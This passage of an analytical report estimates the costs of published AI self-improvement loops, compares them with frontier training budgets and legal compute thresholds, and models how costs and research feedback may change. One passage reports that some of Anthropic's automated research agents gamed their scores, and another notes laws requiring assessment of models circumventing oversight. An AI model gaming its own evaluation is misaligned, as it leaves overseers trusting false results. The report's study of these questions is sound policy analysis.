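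The GPU-hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training rule gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.788 million hours, the chips had to average 33% of their peak speed at standard precision. A competent team could achieve that, and the true share was lower because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at a lower precision, for which the peak is higher.

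The $5.6 million figure is disputed because of what it excludes. DeepSeek stated that it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

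These numbers are compatible because they cover different spending. The $5.6 million is the rental value of one successful run, while SemiAnalysis estimated what the company had spent on equipment used for many projects. The cost of all the research compute for V3, including the final run, would lie in between. If the final run accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of that cost, as at the three companies above, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. The $294,000 for R1 covers even less, because it excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was trained from.

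### The published loops beside these budgets

The table shows how many times each budget would pay for experiments described earlier. It uses $5.6 million for V3's final run, $390 million for GPT-4.5's, and $5 billion for OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024.

| Experiment | What it improved | Cost | DeepSeek-V3 final run | GPT-4.5 final run | OpenAI research compute, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
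| SIFT with o3-mini, one run | Scaffold | $87 | 64,000 | 4.5 million | 57 million |
| Athanor, team of four | Weights of a 4-billion-parameter model | $12,000 | 465 | 32,500 | 417,000 |
| Anthropic's automated researchers, April | Training methods for small models | $18,000 | 310 | 21,700 | 278,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main run | Scaffold | $22,000 | 253 | 17,700 | 227,000 |
| RSI Arena, whole study | Weights of ten copies of a small model | $47,000 | 119 | 8,300 | 106,000 |
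| Darwin Gödel Machine, all experiments | Scaffold | $60,000 | 93 | 6,500 | 83,000 |
| ScientistTwo on 107 papers | Published AI methods | $403,000 | 14 | 970 | 12,400 |

The GPT-4.5 column could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which matters little when the ratios are in the thousands. The costs in the table exclude salaries, except that the price of tokens or rented chips covers some of the provider's salaries.

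The size of the gap depends much more on which frontier budget is used for comparison. DeepSeek-V3's final run cost 253 times as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, a difference that a well-funded startup could afford. OpenAI spent almost a thousand times as much on research compute as DeepSeek-V3's final run cost. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spent $22,000 on compute every 18 seconds, which is what the Darwin Gödel Machine run cost.

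### The same comparison in FLOP

Converting $22,000 of tokens into computation requires assumptions about the price of a token, the share of tokens that came from the cache, and the size of the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a tenth of the tokens were output and the system used no caching, the average price was $4.20 per million, and $22,000 bought 5.2 billion tokens.

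With caching, the same money buys many more tokens but less computation. In the 31-round example near the start, 990,000 of about 1.07 million tokens came from the cache. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, with cached input at $0.30 per million tokens, that task costs $0.72. The $22,000 would cover about 30,500 such tasks, or 33 billion tokens, of which the model would process 2.4 billion in full. So the model probably processed between 2.4 billion and 5.2 billion tokens in full.

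Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, so the table uses a range of 50 billion to 400 billion active parameters. It counts 2 FLOPs per active parameter per token, which ignores some extra arithmetic for long prompts. For comparison, it also converts 1,000 H100 GPU-hours to FLOPs, which is close to the 960 GPU-hours in SERA's training recipe.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$22,000 of tokens** | | | |
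| Tokens processed afresh | 2.4 billion | 4 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 100 billion | 400 billion |
| Computation | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| **1,000 GPU-hours** | | | |
| Share of peak speed | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| Computation | 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The 5% is for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak for it in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the low figure could be five times lower. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

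The high estimate for tokens is probably too high. If GPUs run at 10% of their peak speed, which is plausible for running a model, the 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in that estimate would take 11,800 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost Anthropic about $23,600, more than it charged. The middle estimate would cost it about $4,500, a fifth of what it charged.

In the middle column, $22,000 of tokens represents nearly the same amount of computation as 1,000 GPU-hours, which cost only about $2,000. A dollar of chip rental bought roughly ten times as much computation as a dollar of API fees. The higher API price covers the provider's margin and idle chips, and access to a much better model than the renter could train.

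Grok 4's training took about 600,000 times as much computation as either. At $700 million, it cost about 32,000 times as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's run. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 4,000 times as much computation as that run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. The site could supply 1,000 GPU-hours in about five seconds, and GPT-4.5's 185 million in 11 days.

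### Who paid for the model?

All of these ratios are arguably unfair to the laboratories. The $390 million covered training a model, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine spent its $22,000 on building better tools for a rented model, which Anthropic had already paid to train and which the experiment left unchanged.

Results on the same benchmark support the critic. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on, while Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of the full set. Different scaffolds and training aimed at coding explain some of the difference, but no published scaffold search on an older model has scored close to 97%.

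The objection also applies to training loops. Each agent in RSI Arena started from a base model that Nvidia had pretrained. Assuming Nvidia used 20 trillion tokens, pretraining took 6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 25% of peak throughput and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $800,000, nearly 300 times the cost of GPT-6 Astra's search. Astra closed most of the gap between Nvidia's base and finished models, but Nvidia's pretraining had already used most of the total computation.

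Someone who rents access to a model doesn't have to pay to train it. Repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine's run takes $22,000, whatever the underlying model cost to build, so the cost of the run limits who can do it. Open-weight base models are free to download.

We can test the reply by assigning the run its share of the provider's full compute bill. In 2025, Anthropic spent $1.59 on compute, including research on later models, for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, $22,000 in fees corresponds to about $35,000 of compute, with investors covering the difference. Including this subsidy raises the cost of the run by about 60%, which is small compared with a ratio of 17,700. By the third quarter of 2026, customers were paying $1.72 for every dollar Anthropic spent on compute, so the subsidy had ended, at least for compute.

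The share is small only because so many customers split the cost. The $22,000 figure determines who can afford to run a scaffold loop, and the training budget is irrelevant to that as long as someone keeps renting out a good model. But $22,000 is not an estimate of what it would cost to make a more capable frontier model. A loop that did that would need its own training runs, and the closest guide to its cost is a laboratory's research compute, which costs billions of dollars a year.

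Frontier laboratories can run a self-improvement loop and also train their next model on what it finds. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the company's core business plan. If that reading is right, some of Anthropic's compute spending already goes to self-improvement loops, possibly much larger than any in the table, though the expense totals don't show how much.

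## Who can run such loops today, and do compute rules reach them?

A single run of any loop described so far costs less than $50,000. A university group could pay for any of them, and an individual could afford many. None comes near the compute thresholds in European or American law. Those thresholds apply to the computation used to train a model, so a scaffold loop, which doesn't train one, would stay outside them at almost any price.

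### What each budget pays for

The table sorts the loops by run cost, using the figures and estimates from earlier sections.

| Budget | Loops that fit | What they improve |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, up to about $1,000 | SelfSearch ($4), Gödel Agent ($15), one PostTrainBench run (up to $60), SIFT ($34 to $87), Hyperagents ($225 to $305), three iterations of STOP ($540) | Scaffolds tested on short or cheap tasks; a small model's score on one benchmark |
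| University group, up to about $50,000 | Self-Improving Coding Agent ($7,000), Athanor ($12,000), Group-Evolving Agents ($13,000), Darwin Gödel Machine ($22,000), the whole RSI Arena study ($47,000) | Coding agents tested on real bugs; post-training of models with up to 30 billion parameters |
| Funded start-up, up to several million dollars | Darwin Gödel Machine and two comparison versions with three seeds each ($126,000), ScientistTwo on 107 papers ($403,000), a conclusive ignition test for AIDE² ($480,000) | Much the same things, with enough repeats to show which method works |
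| Frontier laboratory, hundreds of millions and up | No complete published loop | The frontier model itself |

The start-up row contains repeats, comparisons and one system applied to a hundred papers, but no single run of a loop. A start-up with a few million dollars could also pretrain a model, since DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.6 million at rental prices, but nobody has published a self-improvement loop at that scale. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that firms pursuing self-improving software are raising hundreds of millions in capital.

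OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 of tokens a day at API prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. At $7,000 a day, a researcher would match the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 cost in just over three days and use about $1.6 million of tokens in a 230-day working year. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, because it doesn't pay API prices for its own models.

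### Who wrote the papers, and what academics can use

The organizations that developed these systems fit the tiers only loosely. Universities produced several of the mid-priced systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine (King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia) and Group-Evolving Agents (University of California, Santa Barbara). But a university and a start-up, Sakana AI, jointly developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, and AIDE² came from another start-up, Weco AI. Hyperagents, which an individual could rerun for about $300, involved researchers at Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. A system's low run cost therefore doesn't reliably show who could have developed it.

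Survey evidence suggests that hardware is a bigger obstacle for academics than the table implies. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. About two thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 or less out of 5, and only a tenth had access to H100s. Some waited days for a free chip. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and two years old, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

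Who can run a loop depends partly on how many GPUs it needs and for how long. A PostTrainBench run needs one H100 for ten hours, which anyone with a credit card can rent for $25 to $30. To use its full 1,000 GPU-hours in six days, an RSI Arena agent has to keep seven GPUs running continuously, and Athanor's agents had 32 GPUs for more than four days. A shared university cluster with a queue is badly suited to such sustained use, because a job that waits a day for a GPU delays every later iteration by a day.

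Scaffold loops, by contrast, need no chips but do need cash for API fees, and a group that owns a cluster can't use its GPU time to pay Anthropic.

### Limits other than money

Providers set rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, and new customers usually start with low caps. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run used an estimated 5 billion to 33 billion tokens over two weeks, an average of 260,000 to 1.6 million tokens per minute. Someone with the $22,000 but a much lower cap could still run the loop, though it might take months.

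Providers' terms matter more for training loops. Commercial terms commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. Training a new model on a rented model's answers may therefore violate them, but using a rented model to rewrite a scaffold doesn't raise this problem.

Outsiders also can't buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 create training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the API fees may well have been modest, but no outsider could have repeated the experiment at any price. Outsiders can't pay to change the weights of any leading commercial model either.

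Skilled staff are harder to quantify. Published recipes make a loop easy to start, but somebody still has to notice when the agents game their score, as some of Anthropic's did in April. A group without experience in spotting this could run the same loop for the same money and believe a false result.

Chip supply mainly limits large projects and some countries. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Buyers who smuggle on that scale evidently can't get the chips they want legally. A loop that needs 8 or 32 chips is much less exposed to export controls than a frontier training run.

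Open-weight models loosen several of these limits. A university can run one on GPUs it already owns instead of paying a provider for agent tokens. Only the hardware limits how fast the group can run the model, no provider can withdraw it, and the group can change its weights. The saving is less certain for a group that has to rent chips, because it also pays for idle hours. Open-weight models are also usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

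### What the laboratories do themselves

Much less is public about loops inside the frontier laboratories, which have the strongest models. TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an October report as a rare look at these efforts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

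Those releases describe heavy use of agents under human direction. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. By "leads", Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's internal agent use with its labour costs.

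The most detailed outside assessment is METR's November report on Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. It observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

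These figures mix agents that fix bugs, agents that run experiments and agents that improve other agents, so none of them is the price of a loop. Even the laboratories themselves might not separate these costs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not yet reached the point where an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and that this would depend on having enough compute.

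### What the laws count

Four laws use training-compute thresholds to determine which models or developers need extra oversight. The table's last column gives the approximate cost of reaching each threshold on rented H100s, at 40% of peak speed and $2 per GPU-hour.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Does inference count? | Cost of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | Only when it contributes to training, for example by generating synthetic data | $14 million |
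| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Not mentioned | $140 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same | Not mentioned | $140 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same | Not listed | $140 million |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. The Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, an exemption that would probably cover most university experiments.

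The American laws combine a compute test with a revenue test. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

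The New York State Senate's (2026) printed text of the amended RAISE Act has the same two definitions. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the law's thresholds "materially identical" to those in the other two states.

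California's SB 53 doesn't mention inference. But its compute total includes reinforcement learning and doesn't exclude the answers a model generates during it, so those presumably count. Tokens an agent uses to test a new scaffold don't count, because no weights change.

### Where the published runs fall

The Darwin Gödel Machine used no training compute. Even if regulators counted every token it processed, its total would be 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the middle estimate, which is 1/12,500 of the European threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) and 1/125,000 of the American one (10²⁶ FLOP). At the same price per FLOP, a scaffold loop would have to spend about $275 million on API fees to reach the European threshold and $2.75 billion to reach the American one. Counting inference would therefore cover large loops at frontier laboratories but none of the published ones.

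Training loops do use computation that counts toward the thresholds, but very little. GPT-6 Astra's 761 GPU-hours in RSI Arena come to about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP at a quarter of peak speed. Even with the estimated 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP that Nvidia used for the base model, the total is under 4% of the EU threshold and under 0.4% of the American one.

The American definitions also apply to one model at a time. If a loop trains a thousand small candidates and keeps the best, their training compute isn't added together, even though most of the money goes to the search.

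One opponent of the Illinois bill, quoted in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, argued that smaller companies adapting open-source models would typically fall under its definition. California's wording seems to rule that out for modifications that use little compute, since a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. If Illinois's definition is the same in substance, a company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model for $12,000 should be outside it too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a more explicit test, under which a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Astra used less than a hundredth of that amount.

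A start-up with $140 million for computing could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before earning any revenue. California would then treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it deployed the model, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A start-up that kept its model in-house to run a self-improvement loop would therefore avoid the duties most relevant to the loop, unless an affiliate's revenue made it a large developer.

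Those duties do apply to the largest laboratories. SB 53 requires them to assess risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to send the state a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months. The law therefore covers a loop run inside Anthropic or OpenAI long before any release, provided the developer's assessment includes it. The state keeps the summaries confidential, so the public may learn little from them.

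### Does it matter that small loops fall outside?

One view is that the laws measure the wrong thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its agent much better at fixing bugs without adding to any compute total a regulator would check. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. California's legislators anticipated the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. CSET adds that the new transparency laws don't focus on signs of progress in automating AI research.

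The opposite view is that there is no reason for compute rules to cover a $22,000 loop if it can't produce a dangerous system. The frozen model still limits what a scaffold can do, and the developer of a rented frontier model has already had to assess it. Training loops at this price mostly help small models catch up with larger ones.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents running on recent frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts reached 15% of its performance gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is an early result based on one technique, and another might have been easier to match. Still, it suggests that a university-sized budget doesn't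 yet buy an AI system that reliably makes new discoveries about how to train AI.

The experiments published so far better support the second view. None of them suggests that an outsider with $50,000 can turn a modest model into one that rivals the frontier. That view is weaker for strong open-weight models. A provider that rents out its model can watch for misuse and close an account, but nobody can do that once the weights are public. The developer's risk assessment also dates from the release, when the best scaffolds were different. California requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but a customer's new scaffold wouldn't trigger that requirement.

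### Lower thresholds and limits on the research itself

Earlier bills set different thresholds. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, one version would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Renting that much computing costs about $42 million, so this version would not have covered any of the published loops either. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered the start-up described above, because it applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

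California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must favour definitions that a developer can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Both criteria favour training compute, which a developer plans in advance. The token use of a loop that runs until it stops improving is much harder to predict.

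Even if the laws don't change, they will cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. Lowering the threshold to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimated total, would catch loops of that size, but it would also cover any training job of about 1,000 GPU-hours, which costs $2,000.

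The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, proposed much stricter rules in a 2025 draft international agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also supervise clusters larger than 16 H100s and restrict research into more capable AI. Athanor's training jobs were too small to reach either compute threshold, but its 32 GPUs would exceed the cluster threshold if they were H100s.

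Another approach targets self-improvement itself. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Read broadly, that covers SelfSearch's $4 search as well as a laboratory's project. The cost of approval depends on whether a person approves the whole run or every change. At $150 an hour, spending ten minutes on each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 changes would cost $2,000, or 9% of the cost of the run. Reviewing SelfSearch's 20 changes at the same rate would cost $500, more than a hundred times the cost of the search.

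Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose instead building AI systems that are good at doing research with people. Anthropic wants laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Such a slowdown would need a trigger that laboratories can measure. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that Anthropic has admitted it is getting harder to rule out that its models have crossed its thresholds for automated AI research. It also reports that GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed metrics that governments could support.

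## How are the costs likely to change?

Repeating a published self-improvement loop should keep getting cheaper, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's search will probably cost a few hundred dollars by 2028. Running a loop with the latest top models may get more expensive, because those models work for longer and need harder tests. Loops that train models also require chips, which are getting cheaper much more slowly than tokens.

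### Cheaper tokens

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. Across other benchmarks and levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year. The fastest drops were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

Self-improvement experiments show a similar decline. Zhang and colleagues paid about $5.83 per SWE-bench task to run the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. The Huxley-Gödel Machine cost about $0.40 per task with GPT-5 mini, and its starting agent already solved 53% of the bugs, compared with 20% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent. By late 2026, SelfSearch's tests with DeepSeek V4 cost under three cents per task. This two-hundredfold drop in under two years is well within Epoch AI's range, but the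 tasks and scaffolds differ, so it doesn't reflect prices alone.

The best models haven't become cheaper per token. Claude Fable 5.2's list prices are about 2.7 times those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main model used in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run could cost several different amounts to repeat today. It included about 2,850 tests (41 agents on 60 tasks each and 39 on 10 each), or up to 3,690 if further tests account for the rest of the $22,000.

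| Late-2026 version of the run | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 | List price, with and without caching | $41,000 to $59,000 |
| Same number of tests, Claude Opus 5 | $1.29 per bug | $3,700 to $4,800 |
| Same number of tests, GPT-5 mini | $0.40 per test | $1,100 to $1,500 |
| Same number of tests, DeepSeek V4 | 2.6 cents per test | $75 to $95 |

The GPT-5 mini version would be closest to repeating the original experiment, because that model still fails on plenty of bugs that a scaffold search could work on. Running it with Opus 5 would also cost much less than the original run, but Opus 5 already fixes 97% of the bugs, leaving few for the search to work on. The DeepSeek figure is the least certain because it comes from a different mix of tasks.

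### Longer tasks

A group that wants to improve a strong agent needs harder tasks, and these use far more tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models 77 tasks each, with up to three hours per task. The tasks include repairing a climate-analysis program, playing chess against a very strong engine, and rebuilding a piece of scientific software from examples of its output. Four of the models show the range of costs:

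| Model | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost of all 77 tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 4.4 million | $3.71 | $285 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.2 million | $32.09 | $2,470 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.5 million | $67.60 | $5,200 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 million | $397.16 | $30,581 | 37 |

Astra solved five more tasks than Sol for an extra $25,400, or about $5,100 per additional task. It used 18% more tokens, so nearly all of the extra cost came from its higher price, which averaged about $10 per million tokens, compared with $2 for Sol.

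Between 83% and 99% of each model's total cost went to tasks it never solved. Astra's unsolved tasks cost $664 on average, compared with $101 for the tasks it solved.

Because the scaffold resends the whole history every round, token use grows much faster than the number of rounds. If the first prompt has p tokens and each round adds g more, then over n rounds the model reads

n × p + g × n(n − 1)/2

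tokens. In the 31-round example near the start, with p = 4,000 and g = 2,000, that comes to about 1.05 million. Astra averaged about 213 calls per task. With the same p and g, 213 rounds would take 46 million input tokens, not far from the 39.4 million that Li and colleagues report. Seven times as many rounds therefore need about 44 times as many input tokens.

At Fable 5.2's prices, caching cuts the cost of the 213-round example from $372 to $17. Li and colleagues assumed no caching discount, so a group that uses caching well could pay far less than they estimate. Even with caching, the 213-round run costs about 13 times as much as the 31-round one.

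The last hour is the most expensive for the same reason. Across all the models, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solved tasks, while the third accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solved tasks. Stopping every run after an hour would save over 80% of the money. It would also change the rankings, because some models work slowly but well. Hunyuan hy4, for example, would drop from fourth place to ninth. A self-improvement loop that tested agents this way would tend to select fast ones.

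Partial credit is a less risky way to save money, because a failed run can still provide information about the agent. On 30 of the tasks, the average score was 0.22 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.65 with scoring for each stage of the work. A loop could use the stage scores to tell apart two agents that both failed.

At these prices, many groups could not afford a search as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Its 2,850 tests would cost about $10,600 with Hunyuan hy4, $193,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.1 million with GPT-6 Astra, before any caching discount.

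### Are agents becoming more expensive per hour of work?

The philosopher Toby Ord examined this trend in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026). He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a person would need to do the same task. If the agent costs $60 to run on a task that would take a person four hours, it costs $15 an hour, or $30 per successful hour if it fails half the time.

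Ord applied this to METR's data on how long a task each model can complete about half the time. He found some evidence that the hourly cost of tasks at that length was rising, and that for some models it was approaching what a person would charge. If he is right, part of the growth in task length comes from spending more on each attempt, and the tasks that agents can do at a reasonable price are shorter than the record lengths.

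In METR's own 2025 paper on task length, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have been paid for the same work. This more favourable result is compatible with Ord's, because most successful runs are on tasks well within a model's ability and Ord looked at tasks at the limit of that ability. Li and colleagues' results fit Ord's argument, since a solved task cost about eight times as much in the third hour as in the first. They don't report how long people would take, so their results can't be used to calculate an hourly cost in Ord's sense.

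Ord's concern also applies only to the longest tasks a model can manage. If the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold a year, the $60 job will cost $6 after one year. By then, the newest model may be attempting eight-hour jobs, which would cost more.

### Why better agents cost more to test

As an agent improves, a benchmark has fewer failures left to measure. Suppose a change to the scaffold eliminates a fifth of an agent's failures. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks would rise to 60%, and one that solves 97% would rise to 97.6%. The sample-size rule used earlier for repeat runs also works for tasks:

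n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the share of tasks solved and δ is the improvement. Detecting the improvement takes about 400 tasks per version for the weaker agent and 12,900 for the stronger one, or 32 times as many. At $1.29 each, 12,900 tasks cost about $16,700. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce both task counts, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

Researchers are moving to harder benchmarks, where each task costs more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

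Some tests need expensive computing even if the agent is cheap. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to control simulated robots and revised them after seeing them fail. The study used about 20,600 GPU-hours, mostly to simulate the robots, at an estimated cost of $70,000. Model calls for the 2,500 editing sessions cost another $36,500, so free tokens would have cut the total by only about a third.

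A better editing model can still be worth a slightly higher price in such a loop if it avoids wasting simulator time. After two rounds of feedback, Claude Opus 5's success rate at high effort rose from 41% to 81%, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 43% to 48%.

Training loops have the same problem with every candidate, and so do some tasks in Ma, Gao and colleagues' *RLE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as robotics engineers. In one task, the agent has to train a controller that makes a simulated humanoid copy human movements, and it can judge its training plan only by the finished controller.

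GPU rental prices haven't fallen the way token prices have. In September 2026, specialist companies charged at least as much for an H100 as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5's training. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but the improvement is far less than tenfold a year.

### Can cheap researchers make up for scarce chips?

AI research needs people or agents to think of ideas and write code, and chips to test the ideas. If agents make the thinking and coding nearly free, progress may speed up a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how well extra labour can make up for limited compute.

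Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It shows how readily one input can take the place of another. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1, a large enough supply of one can make up for any shortage of the other. A standard formula for output when labour L and experimental compute E matter equally is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

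The table shows how much research output rises if agents multiply labour and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can't quite double output, so a laboratory has to buy chips to go faster, and cheaper tokens hardly help. With an elasticity of 2, cheap agents could replace a lot of spending on experiments.

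A similar limit applies within labour. In the discussion of Kwa's analysis of faster coding at Anthropic, one reader gives an example where half of all working time goes on tasks other than coding, and extra code can't replace that other work. In that case, faster coding can at most double output.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research. The best-known attempt, by Whitfill and Wu in 2025, used changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, and its results were inconclusive. A laboratory could measure σ directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive.

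### When would progress speed itself up?

Even without knowing σ, researchers can ask whether the whole loop is strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

They describe several feedback loops. Each better algorithm changes how hard it is to find the next one, and in most industries each improvement makes the next harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which can help find further algorithms. In a slower loop, capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data.

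For the loop that runs through model capability, acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × s > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers set it to 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The slope, s, is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. The remaining term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability.

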